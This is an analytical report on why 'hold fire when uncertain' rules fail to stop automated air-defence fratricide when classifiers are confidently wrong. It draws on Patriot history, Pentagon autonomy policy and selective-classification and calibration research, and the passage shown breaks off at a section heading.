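# Confident misclassification and why "hold fire when uncertain" rules fail to prevent automated fratricide

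## How an air defence decides to fire, and where "hold fire when uncertain" comes in

Fratricide, or friendly fire, is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Air defences are prone to it because they must identify fast, distant objects quickly, and because friendly aircraft often share the sky with enemy aircraft. Computers now do much of this identification. An obvious precaution is to have the system hold fire, or refer the case to a human, whenever its identification is uncertain. But this rule is not triggered when the system misidentifies a friendly aircraft without reporting any uncertainty.

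### From echo to launch

Suppose a friendly jet is flying home past a battery of surface-to-air missiles. The battery's radar sends out pulses, and a little of the energy bounces back off the jet. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. A single echo could be birds, weather or noise in the receiver, so the software opens a track only when several echoes in a row fit the path of one moving object. A track is a running record of that object's position, speed, height and heading. From then on the crew and the computer work with the track, and the crew may never see the jet itself. The track can already be wrong at this stage, because two aircraft in close formation may produce one track, one aircraft may produce two, and interference can produce a track where there is no aircraft.

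The next step is classification, which means deciding what kind of object the track is. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working with Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery may face aeroplanes, drones, cruise missiles, short-range ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions and so threaten the battery itself. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, a cruise missile tends to fly low and level, and an anti-radiation missile heads for the radar. Classification software compares the track with descriptions of how each type moves. Engineers may have written these descriptions as explicit rules, as they did for the Patriot of 2003, or a machine-learning program may have extracted them from examples. Either way, the software produces a label, sometimes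 with a number attached. A jet descending towards an airfield behind the battery can fit the wrong description quite well for part of its flight.

Identification means deciding whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. It needs different evidence from classification, because both sides may fly the same type of aircraft. Crews use flight plans, agreed corridors and heights for friendly traffic, and reports from other radars and from the controllers managing the aircraft. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery transmits a coded radio query and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer with the right code. Military versions encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily fake a reply.

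The name is a little misleading, because the exchange can confirm a friend but not a foe. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence of anything, because friendly and enemy aircraft alike may fail to reply. A friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed, or the pilot may have switched it off over enemy territory and forgotten to switch it back on. Someone may have loaded yesterday's codes. The aircraft's own wing or a ridge may block the signal, replies from several aircraft may overlap and garble one another, or the battery's own equipment may be faulty.

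A classification mistake can also make the missing IFF reply look normal. Missiles do not carry transponders, so once the software has labelled the jet a missile, an operator has no reason to find the silence odd and may even take it as support for the label. Two unrelated faults, a bad match in the classifier and a dead transponder, then look like two pieces of evidence that the jet is a missile.

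Once a track has a label and an allegiance, a person or a machine has to decide whether the battery may shoot. Hawley's account of Patriot breaks the process into a series of questions: what is it, whose is it, is it hostile and a valid target, and should we engage? The last two depend on the rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when a unit may use force and on whose authority. Higher levels of command are also involved in the decision. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force has operational control over them and can reserve the authority to engage for itself.

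Self-defence is the usual exception. If a missile is heading for the battery, there may be no time to ask permission, and the rules may let the crew fire on its own authority. Classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile therefore means that fewer people have to agree before launch. In one of the two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, the crew fired under this exception.

After a decision to fire, the missile launches and manoeuvres towards its target. A Patriot operator can still abort it in flight, but only if something prompts them to do so in the few seconds available.

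### Automatic and semi-automatic modes

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who hesitates therefore in effect holds fire in semi-automatic mode but allows the shot in automatic mode. Engineers often describe the human as "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second.

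The operator's options depend on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the operator can examine the track, ask headquarters about it, wait for more radar data, or decline to fire. In automatic mode, the process is already running, and the operator can halt the engagement or abort the missile. Hawley complains that automatic mode is mostly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where a crew could steer the system's logic without switching the automation off. Crews can improvise one by leaving the launchers on standby, so that the computer keeps processing tracks but cannot fire until someone returns a launcher to ready. This gives commanders another chance to check the target, but if the system is still in automatic mode and has a target waiting, an order to make a launcher ready can amount to an order to fire.

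By Hawley's account, the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war the tolerance for mistakes would have been very high. Safeguard's operating environment was also far less cluttered than the lower air in which Patriot works, where misclassification and misidentification are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 gave the system a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which crews then faced in the 1991 Gulf War. The engagement process for these missiles is too complicated and too short for a person to take each step, so crews switched to automatic.

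That reason still applies. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insist on approving every shot, and he also considers too little trust in the automation dangerous. Anyone proposing to keep every air defence in semi-automatic mode therefore has to address the case in which the battery really is under attack and the crew is too slow.

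### The forms a hold-fire rule takes

A hold-fire rule is meant to combine the speed of one mode when the case is clear with the restraint of the other when it is not. It is a kind of abstention rule, which withholds action or refers the case to a human when reported confidence is below a set level. Confidence here means the degree of certainty the system reports, whether as a number or as a firm label on a display. The rule can be applied at several points.

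The most literal version of "hold fire when uncertain" is a confidence threshold in software. Suppose the designers set it at 95%, and the classifier labels the friendly jet an anti-radiation missile. The system holds fire if the classifier's confidence is 80% but may shoot if it is 97%, even though the label is equally wrong in both cases. A higher threshold will stop more of the wrong shots, but it will also stop some of the right ones, which in missile defence lets a warhead through.

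Other systems give the crew labels without numbers, so the equivalent rule is a ban on engaging any track labelled "unknown". How much this protects depends on how readily the system applies that label. If the software always picks the best match from a fixed list of threats, or if a default setting turns a missing IFF reply into "hostile", few tracks will be labelled "unknown" and the ban will seldom apply. Similarly, Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle" because they work in black and white and have little capacity for ambiguous situations, which they leave to the operators.

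Commanders can also restrain fire with a weapons-control order that covers every unit in an area. American and NATO forces use three levels. Under "weapons free", units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Units may therefore fire at an "unknown" track under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". "Weapons hold" is the most robust of the three because it restrains a unit regardless of the computer's confidence in its classification of a track. But it still allows self-defence, and a friendly jet misclassified as an incoming anti-radiation missile falls within that exception.

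Finally, the system can refer a case to an operator when its reported confidence is low, so a confident mistake is never referred. This differs from semi-automatic mode, in which the operator sees every case, including the confident mistakes. Seeing them helps only if the operator has some reason to disbelieve the display, such as a radio call from a controller or a flight plan that shows a friendly aircraft in that place at that time.

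### The Pentagon's version

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains a requirement of this kind. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon system will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

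This clause is broader than a confidence threshold because it covers any limit a commander might set, including limits unrelated to recognising targets, such as how long a missile may search or how far it may travel. It is narrower because it takes effect only if something detects that the system has reached a limit. A clock can detect that time has run out, and a navigation unit can detect that the weapon has left its area. But detecting that the target is not the one the commander intended requires a correct identification, which is what has failed in a case of fratricide. When the software has labelled a friendly jet a missile, the shot falls inside the time window and the defended area, and nothing triggers the clause because the shot also matches the commander's intentions by every measurement the system can make.

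The directive also requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, which includes friendly aircraft. The department wants this risk reduced to acceptable levels while the system still meets its mission, and it adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A threshold so high that the battery almost never fires would therefore not fit the policy.

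Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, those officials must verify that the design meets the terminate-or-ask requirement. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from senior review if their intended targets are equipment and not people, but they must still meet the requirement. Because the exemption depends on intended use, a missile defence can qualify even if it could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

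The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive mentioned only a timeframe, and had systems "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input". The 2023 version replaced "seek" with "obtain", which is stricter if read literally, because a system that requests input and receives none has sought it but not obtained it. It also dropped the word "human", but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person. Scharre (2023), who had earlier helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, noted that the new version adds a geographic limit and that its measures no longer have to "ensure" that systems behave this way, but have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

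On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December 2026 there was no reliable public report that the department had issued the update, so the 2023 text is the latest one to go by. The memorandum sets no rule about uncertainty. It calls for robust AI, defined as AI that maintains a level of performance even "outside intended operating conditions", which is where a hold-fire rule would be needed most.

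Two commentaries published during the wait bear on where such a rule should sit. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), urges the department to count targeting software as a weapon system, along with the munition it commands. This makes sense for fratricide, because the wrong label usually arises upstream of the missile. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". In those weapons, the requirement for human approval is an instruction to the crew, and the hardware would work just as well without it.

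### The argument against relying on the rule

The case against hold-fire rules depends on confident errors, which are wrong classifications or identifications that the system reports with confidence above the threshold. Evidence of these errors comes from air-defence computers running programmed rules, crews who made the identification themselves, and machine-learning classifiers in laboratory tests. A result from one of these sources does not necessarily apply to the others.

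1. **A hold-fire rule acts only on doubt that the system reports.** This is close to true by definition. A track that arrives above the threshold, or under any label other than "unknown", passes straight through. Blanket restrictions such as "weapons hold" escape the premise in part, because they do not wait for the system to report doubt about a particular track.

2. **Systems can be wrong without reporting doubt, and this happens in the conditions where fratricide occurs.** Those conditions include crowded airspace, dead transponders, radar interference and flight paths that the designers did not foresee. Both halves need evidence. If systems nearly always reported low confidence in such conditions, the rule would catch most of the errors and the argument would fail here.

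3. **The operator often adds no independent doubt.** An operator who sees only the track and its label, and has seconds to respond, has little to set against them. Hawley's view is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice "a de facto fully automated system". The premise claims "often" and not "always": a crew with a separate source of information, and the time to use it, can still stop a bad shot.

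4. **Therefore the rule does not stop these cases.** The conclusion covers confident errors that no human catches. It leaves untouched the cases in which the system does report doubt, where the rule may work exactly as its designers hoped.

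## The abstention rule as a decision rule: what it promises and on what conditions

When a system reports its confidence accurately, a threshold on that confidence is the best way to decide which cases to leave alone. The proof is more than fifty years old and is the strongest argument for building a hold-fire rule into a weapon, but it assumes that the reported confidence is accurate.

### Chow's rule

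The proof comes from C. K. Chow of IBM, who began in the 1950s with machines that read printed characters. A smudged character may be a 3 or an 8, and a machine that must label every character will sometimes mislabel one. Chow let the machine reject a character instead, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best way to use that option.

The rule starts from the probability of each possible answer, given the evidence. Call the highest of these $p$. The most probable answer then has a $1-p$ chance of being wrong. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of $c$, accepting that answer has the lower expected loss whenever $1-p < c$, or $p > 1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$. The machine should then answer whenever $p$ is above 0.8, whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96.

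No other rule makes fewer errors than Chow's rule with the same number of rejections. A different rule would have to accept some cases that Chow's rule rejects in place of some that it accepts, and the rejected cases have a higher chance of error.

A good classifier can also use a strict threshold and still answer most of the time. The rule rejects a case only when the most probable answer has more than a $1-t$ chance of being wrong, where $t$ is the threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, use this to show that the rejection rate is at most the error rate the classifier would have if it never rejected, divided by $1-t$. For example, a classifier that would be wrong 1% of the time if it answered every case rejects at most 20% of cases at a threshold of 0.95.

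### Setting the threshold from the costs

The version above gives every error the same cost, which makes little sense for an air defence. Let $C_f$ be the cost of killing a friend and $C_m$ the cost of letting a real attacker through, and let $p$ now stand for the probability that the track is hostile. Correct decisions cost nothing. Firing costs $(1-p)C_f$ on average, because the track is friendly with probability $1-p$, and holding fire costs $pC_m$. Firing is therefore cheaper when $(1-p)C_f < pC_m$, which rearranges to

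$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general formula in which correct decisions can also have costs. The units do not matter, because multiplying both costs by the same number does not change the threshold.

Suppose a commander judges that killing a friend would be 19 times as bad as letting this attacker through. With $C_f = 19$ and $C_m = 1$, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. Now suppose that the track may be an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. Letting it through could kill the crew and destroy the radar that protects everyone behind them. If $C_m$ rises to 10 and $C_f$ stays at 19, the threshold drops to 19/29, or about 0.66. If the track has an 80% probability of being hostile, the rule holds fire in the first case but engages in the second.

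This is why it is rational for self-defence to lower the threshold for firing, which can even fall below one half. Elkan points out that it can be best to act as if one answer were true when another is more probable, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If $C_m$ were 38, twice the cost of killing a friend, a battery following the formula would fire at a track with only a 34% probability of being hostile.

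It also makes one kind of wrong label particularly harmful. If the software labels a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile, the label raises the reported probability that the track is hostile. The label also makes holding fire look more dangerous, which lowers the threshold that probability must exceed.

### What holding fire costs

A battery can avoid fratricide completely by never firing. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper for the Pentagon's missile-defence planners, treats this as one end of a scale. The other end is to call everything hostile and so engage every attacker and every friend. All the sensible rules lie between the two, and each accepts some risk to friendly aircraft in exchange for some defence.

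Ralston worked through an example with invented figures, in which a battery has four sources of evidence: an IFF query, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and a shared data network. He calculated how much more likely each of the 54 possible combinations of readings was to come from a hostile aircraft than from a friendly one. In his tables, 40% of friends and 90% of hostiles fail to answer the IFF query, so silence is only 2.25 times as likely from a hostile as from a friend.

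Ralston then assumed that 90% of aircraft were friendly and that calling a friend hostile was the worst possible error. Under the rule with the lowest expected loss, only two of the 54 combinations count as hostile. In both, IFF gets no reply, the sighting and the recognition sensor indicate a hostile, and the network does not indicate a friend. This rule labels just 0.06% of friends as hostile, but it correctly labels only 13% of hostiles. Most of the other hostiles are labelled "unknown-assume enemy", which would not normally lead the battery to fire. When he raised the share of friendly aircraft to 99%, no combination was strong enough evidence to declare an aircraft hostile, and the rule with the lowest expected loss was never to engage.

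So with mediocre sensors, the best available rule protects friends almost perfectly but lets most attackers past. The 0.06% figure comes from multiplying the sensors' separate failure rates (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3), which is correct only if the sensors fail independently. Ralston assumed this to keep the example simple.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), written for the US Congress after the Gulf War, warns that overly restrictive rules of engagement may cause more additional losses to enemy action than they prevent from friendly fire. It sketches a curve in which total losses fall as precautions against fratricide get stricter, reach a minimum, and then rise again. The study gives no numbers for the curve, so a commander cannot use it to find the minimum.

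The study does suggest that American forces in that war were too lax. Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths, and in many of the incidents the shooter fired quickly despite being in no imminent danger. The study argues that more conservative rules may reduce total casualties when one side can see and shoot much further than the other. When the shooter was in no imminent danger, $C_m$ was small, so the threshold should have been high.

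### Waiting for more data

So far the battery has had only two choices, but it can often keep tracking for a few more seconds and decide then. Suppose that another look would settle what the track is. If the track is an attacker, the delay costs $D$, because the attacker gets closer and leaves less time for a second shot. If it is a friend, the delay costs nothing. Waiting then costs $pD$ on average, and firing at once is better only if

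$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + D}$$

This is the earlier formula with the cost of delay, $D$, in place of the cost of a missed attacker, $C_m$. With $C_f$ still at 19 and $C_m$ at 10, the battery should fire only above 0.99 while the track is far away and $D$ is only 0.2. When $D$ is 1, the threshold is 0.95. At the last moment for an intercept, waiting amounts to letting the attacker through, so $D$ equals $C_m$ and the threshold is 0.66. A fixed threshold of 0.95 is therefore too low early in the approach and too high at the end. If the next look might leave some doubt, waiting is worth less and the thresholds come down somewhat.

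Hellman and Raviv show that if observations are independent, so that each adds new evidence, both the error rate and the rejection rate shrink exponentially as the number of observations grows. Under that condition, a system that waits should soon be able to classify a target, usually correctly.

Successive radar looks at one aircraft are not independent, however. If a jet's descent resembles a missile's in one look, it will probably do so in later looks too. A system that treats the looks as independent will become more confident in the same mistake with each one. A different kind of evidence helps more. Ralston added three imperfect but independent sources to his four, including one that checked whether the aircraft was keeping to the agreed corridors and heights. With the system set to catch half of the hostiles, the share of friends it declared hostile fell from about 1% to about 0.2%.

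Two doctoral theses at the US Air Force Institute of Technology studied target recognition with a reject option and repeated looks. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, found that performance depended on the number of looks and on how much rejection the user would tolerate, and that it may improve when the radar data are less correlated. Albrecht (2005), in *Combat Identification with Sequential Observations, Rejection Option, and Out-of-Library Targets*, included target types the classifiers had not been trained on, and compared a classifier that follows a target's signature over time with one that matches it against templates. In some cases, 25% of the possible threshold settings met the user's requirements with the first classifier but only 1% with the second, so a weak classifier may leave very few usable thresholds.

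### Coverage and selective risk

The cost formula requires someone to say how many missed attackers are as bad as one dead friendly pilot, which many people are reluctant to do. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, raise the same problem for self-driving cars, where it is hard to assign a cost to the autopilot handing control back to the driver. The alternative is to fix a tolerable error rate and answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents both this approach and the cost-based one.

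*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives the modern definitions. A selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$. The classifier $f$ gives an answer for each input $x$, and the selection function $g$ determines whether the system uses it. In the simplest case, $g(x)$ is 1 when the system accepts the answer and 0 when it abstains. Usually $g$ is a threshold on a confidence score.

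Coverage is the share of cases in which the system answers:

$$\phi(f,g) = E[g(X)]$$

Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(f,g)}$$

Here $Y$ is the true answer, $E$ is the average over all cases, and $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a system receives 1,000 tracks, answers on 800 and is wrong on 8 of those, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%.

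A system can meet a demand for zero selective risk by rejecting every case, because it then makes no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some data distributions this is the only way to guarantee zero risk, even with simple classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary.

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how much abstention can achieve with a more modest target. Their method takes labelled examples that a trained neural network has not seen and ranks them by the network's confidence. It then searches for the threshold that accepts the most examples while keeping a statistical upper bound on the error rate below the target. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, which the network alone classified correctly about 93.5% of the time. They asked for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% assurance. The resulting system answered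 on 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those, so abstaining on about a fifth of the images avoided nearly nine-tenths of the errors.

### The two conditions

A hold-fire rule works as intended only if the system's confidence matches its true probability of being correct and the cases it meets in use resemble those its builders tested it on.

The cost formula depends on the first condition because it compares a reported probability with a threshold. Suppose that $C_f = 19$ and $C_m = 1$, and that the system reports a 97% probability that a track is hostile when the true probability is 80%. Under the rule, the system fires. But firing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, almost five times the expected cost of holding fire, which is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

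In Chow's theory, the error rate can be calculated from the reported probabilities without knowing the right answers, provided those probabilities are correct. If they are inflated, the calculated error rate will be too low, so checking the system against its own numbers will not reveal the inflation.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee does not depend on the first condition. It holds for any confidence score, because the method measures errors on labelled examples rather than inferring them from the score. A poor score mostly reduces coverage. The guarantee does require the labelled examples and the later cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that training and testing conditions can be expected to differ in nearly any practical use. If no aircraft in the labelled examples had a dead transponder,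 the guarantee does not cover a mission on which one does.

Strict limits on the error rate also take a lot of testing to verify. Under the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use, about 690 accepted test cases with no errors are enough to show, with 99.9% assurance, that a fixed threshold keeps the error rate below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 69,000 accepted cases, again with no errors.

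Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average error rate over all accepted cases. A selective risk of 1% could mean that errors are spread thinly over every kind of track or that they all fall on friendly jets returning home along one route.

### Why only the highest scores matter

For the pilot of a friendly jet, the relevant number is the chance that the battery will fire at that jet. If the battery fires whenever the hostile score $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and nobody intervenes, this is simply

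$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{friend}) = P(s(X) \ge \tau \mid \text{friend})$$

The formula does not include the average hostile score of friendly aircraft. One classifier might give friendly aircraft an average score of 0.30 but never score one above 0.90. Another might give them an average of 0.02 but score 1 in 500 at 0.99. The second would look much better on most summaries of performance. But with a firing threshold of 0.95, a system using the first would never fire at a friendly aircraft, while one using the second would fire at 1 in 500.

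Raising the threshold to 0.98 does nothing about that 1 in 500. A higher threshold never adds a wrong shot, but it removes one only if the friendly track's score lies between the old threshold and the new one. It also removes correct shots. Suppose a battery would engage 100 tracks at the old threshold, including 5 friendly ones that all score 0.99. If the new threshold excludes 50 attackers, the friendly share of the tracks the battery engages rises from 5% to 10%.

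A stricter threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. With a perfect ranking, a classifier that is right 90% of the time could answer 90% of cases without any errors, because all its mistakes would have the lowest scores. If the scores had nothing to do with correctness, it would be wrong 10% of the time at every threshold. Real classifiers fall in between. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far real classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. The choice of score makes a large difference. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the network answered 60% of the cases, it was wrong on 10% of them with one score and on more than 20% with the other.

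Recalibrating an overconfident system, so that it reports 0.90 where it used to report 0.99, can bring its scores into line with the true probabilities, which the cost formula needs. But the usual methods keep the scores in the same order. If recalibration moves a friendly jet below the threshold, every attacker that had the same score or a lower one also ends up below it, and the battery could have got the same result by raising the threshold. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, a common method of this kind improved calibration but not the ranking.

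To change the order, a system needs a better score. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) shows that the ideal score for an input compares how often such inputs occur among the classifier's correct answers with how often they occur among its mistakes. Heng and Soh estimate this comparison from training examples that the classifier got right and wrong, and their scores outperformed existing ones on a range of image and language tasks. For a weapon, the mistakes are hard to collect because developers can only use the ones that have already turned up.

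## What it means to be confidently wrong

A system makes a confident error when its label is wrong and its reported confidence reaches the threshold for action. Let $\hat{y}(x)$ be the label it gives to a track $x$, $y$ the true label, $s(x)$ the confidence it reports, and $\tau$ the threshold. The error is confident when

$$\hat{y}(x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x) \ge \tau$$

With a confidence threshold of 0.95, labelling a friendly jet a missile at 0.97 is a confident error, while the same label at 0.80 is an uncertain one. If the commander raises the threshold to 0.98, the first mistake is no longer a confident error, even though its score hasn't changed. The term therefore describes a mistake in relation to a rule, not what happens inside the machine.

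*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". A model's scores usually don't help find its unknown unknowns, so the paper's search method needs an outside source of correct answers. The method groups cases with similar features and similar scores, checks a few from each group, and then concentrates on the groups where it has found mistakes. For an air defence battery, the correct answers could come from flying known aircraft past it or from working out afterwards what its tracks really were.

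*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that definitions based on a confidence threshold include expected errors. If a well-calibrated system reports 1,000 tracks as each 97% likely to be hostile, about 30 of them will not be. The paper instead looks for overconfidence, meaning more errors than the reported confidence implies. This report counts both expected and excess errors as confident errors because both get past a hold-fire rule, but they call for different responses. A commander who sets the threshold at 0.95 has already accepted the 30 expected errors, but if 200 of the tracks turn out to be friendly, the other 170 are errors that nobody accepted.

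Poor average calibration is a different problem from being confidently wrong, because it is a property of many reports taken together. A system that reports 70% on tracks where it is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated, but its fault is that it holds fire too often. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a medical risk score can be miscalibrated almost everywhere and still support good decisions at one threshold, as long as it puts cases on the correct side of that threshold.

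A sensor fault differs from a confident misclassification because it affects the classifier's input. If a radar loses its signal and the software drops the track, the sensor has failed but the software hasn't assigned a wrong label. The software can also label a jet as a missile when the radar has measured its speed, height and heading accurately. Faults are most likely to cause confident errors when they produce readings that look normal. For example, a jet with a dead transponder doesn't reply to identification signals, and neither does a missile.

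### Labels without numbers

The definition requires a confidence score, which some systems do not produce. The Patriot of 2003 used programmed rules and showed its crew a symbol for each track. One could object that such a system cannot be confident about anything, because it only checks whether a track meets written limits.

A hold-fire rule can use only the system's output. Suppose the system outputs the label "missile" with no confidence score, and a designer assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every such label. With a threshold of 0.95 the battery never fires, and with a threshold of 0.85 it may fire at every track with that label. Neither threshold separates the doubtful tracks from the clear ones. Since the battery has to be able to shoot at missiles, the label must in practice count as confidence above the threshold. It is therefore reasonable to call a wrong label of this kind a confident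 error.

Researchers in other fields also treat unqualified answers as confident ones. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), which describes automatic checks for mistakes in machine-learning systems, treats human labels as having an effective confidence of 1. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) measures a statement's decisiveness by the hedges it contains and compares this with the model's internal confidence.

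Some rule-based systems calculate more than they display. A track might exceed a speed threshold by 1% or by 50%, and the software might discard the margin. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) distinguish between language models that fail to express their internal uncertainty and models that make "honest mistakes", which are errors made with no internal uncertainty to express. If an air-defence computer discards a narrow margin, engineers can add it to the display and let the hold-fire rule use it, but this would not help with a friendly jet that met every criterion for a missile by a wide margin.

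### Noise and lack of knowledge

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses a coin and a Swahili word to explain two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land, however much they know about it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up.

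Whether two classes can be told apart depends on the available evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes can overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. Similarly, a flight plan can identify a descending jet when repeated radar observations cannot.

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. The probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin no one knows anything about. The difference is irrelevant to someone who has to bet immediately, but it matters to a battery crew that could wait or call headquarters, because they need to know whether more information would help.

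Lack of knowledge is more dangerous when it leaves the reported probability close to 1. Suppose the software has descriptions of only two kinds of object, anti-radiation missiles and cruise missiles, and treats them as equally common. A friendly jet appears. Its track fits both descriptions badly: an anti-radiation missile would produce such a track 1 time in 1,000, and a cruise missile 1 time in 100,000. The software divides the first figure by the sum of the two:

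$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.00001} \approx 0.99$$

The software reports a 99% probability that the jet is an anti-radiation missile. The calculation allows for noise in the radar measurements, but not for the possibility that neither description fits. If the software also had a description of friendly jets in which such a track occurred 1 time in 20, and again treated all the categories as equally common, the probability of an anti-radiation missile would fall to about 2%.

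Engineers could add a check on how well the best description fits, or an "unknown" category. But they would still have to decide what counts as a bad fit, and a jet can fit the wrong description well. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that developers usually ignore uncertainty about whether the model itself is of the right type, because it is hard to measure. Developers can't avoid this problem entirely, since learning from data requires assuming something about where the data came from.

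More data of the same kind may not help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example in which all the training data come from one situation and the question concerns another. An air-defence equivalent would be a battery tested only on aircraft with working transponders. If those flights carry no information about how the software treats an aircraft with a dead transponder, a million more like them won't add any. One flight with the transponder switched off could show how the software treats such an aircraft, provided the result is noise-free.

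A common way to estimate how much a classifier doesn't know is to train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. Young shows that under one form of training, the disagreement can shrink to zero while the real uncertainty stays the same. Under another form, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting settings. Agreement between several classifiers is therefore weak reassurance if they all learned from data with the same gap.

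In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) consider the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic too simple, partly because it encourages people to confuse a model's uncertainty with its accuracy. A decision can be the best one given the model's probabilities and still be bad, because those probabilities may not match reality. Calibrating the probabilities afterwards does not fully solve this because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes, calibration does not show the decision-maker how far a particular prediction may be from the truth.

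### Right on average, wrong about one group

A perfectly calibrated system can still be confidently wrong about almost every member of a small group. In an invented example, a system reports 1,000 tracks as each 98% likely to be hostile.

| Tracks reported as 98% hostile | Number | Actually hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Steep, very fast descent | 700 | 697 | 99.6% |
| Low, level approach | 285 | 281 | 98.6% |
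| Descent towards a friendly airfield, no IFF reply | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |

The classifier reports a 98% probability of being hostile for each of the 1,000 tracks, and 980 of them are hostile. But 13 of the 20 friendly aircraft are in a group of only 15 tracks. A threshold of 0.95 lets the battery engage all 15, and raising it to 0.99 would stop the battery from engaging any of the 1,000. Recalibration would change nothing, because the 98% figure is already correct on average.

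Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. If a calibrated test rates a group of patients as 60% likely to have cancer, 60% of them have it, but the rate might be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. They call the resulting loss of accuracy "grouping loss" and found it in image and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

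They detect it by dividing cases with similar scores into regions and comparing the true rates. This gives only a minimum estimate, because each region may contain further differences. The problem is obvious in the table because the rows separate returning aircraft from everything else. An evaluator who divided the tracks by time of day might never see it. A test with only 100 high-scoring tracks would include one or two from the dangerous group, too few to reveal much.

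### Where confident errors come from

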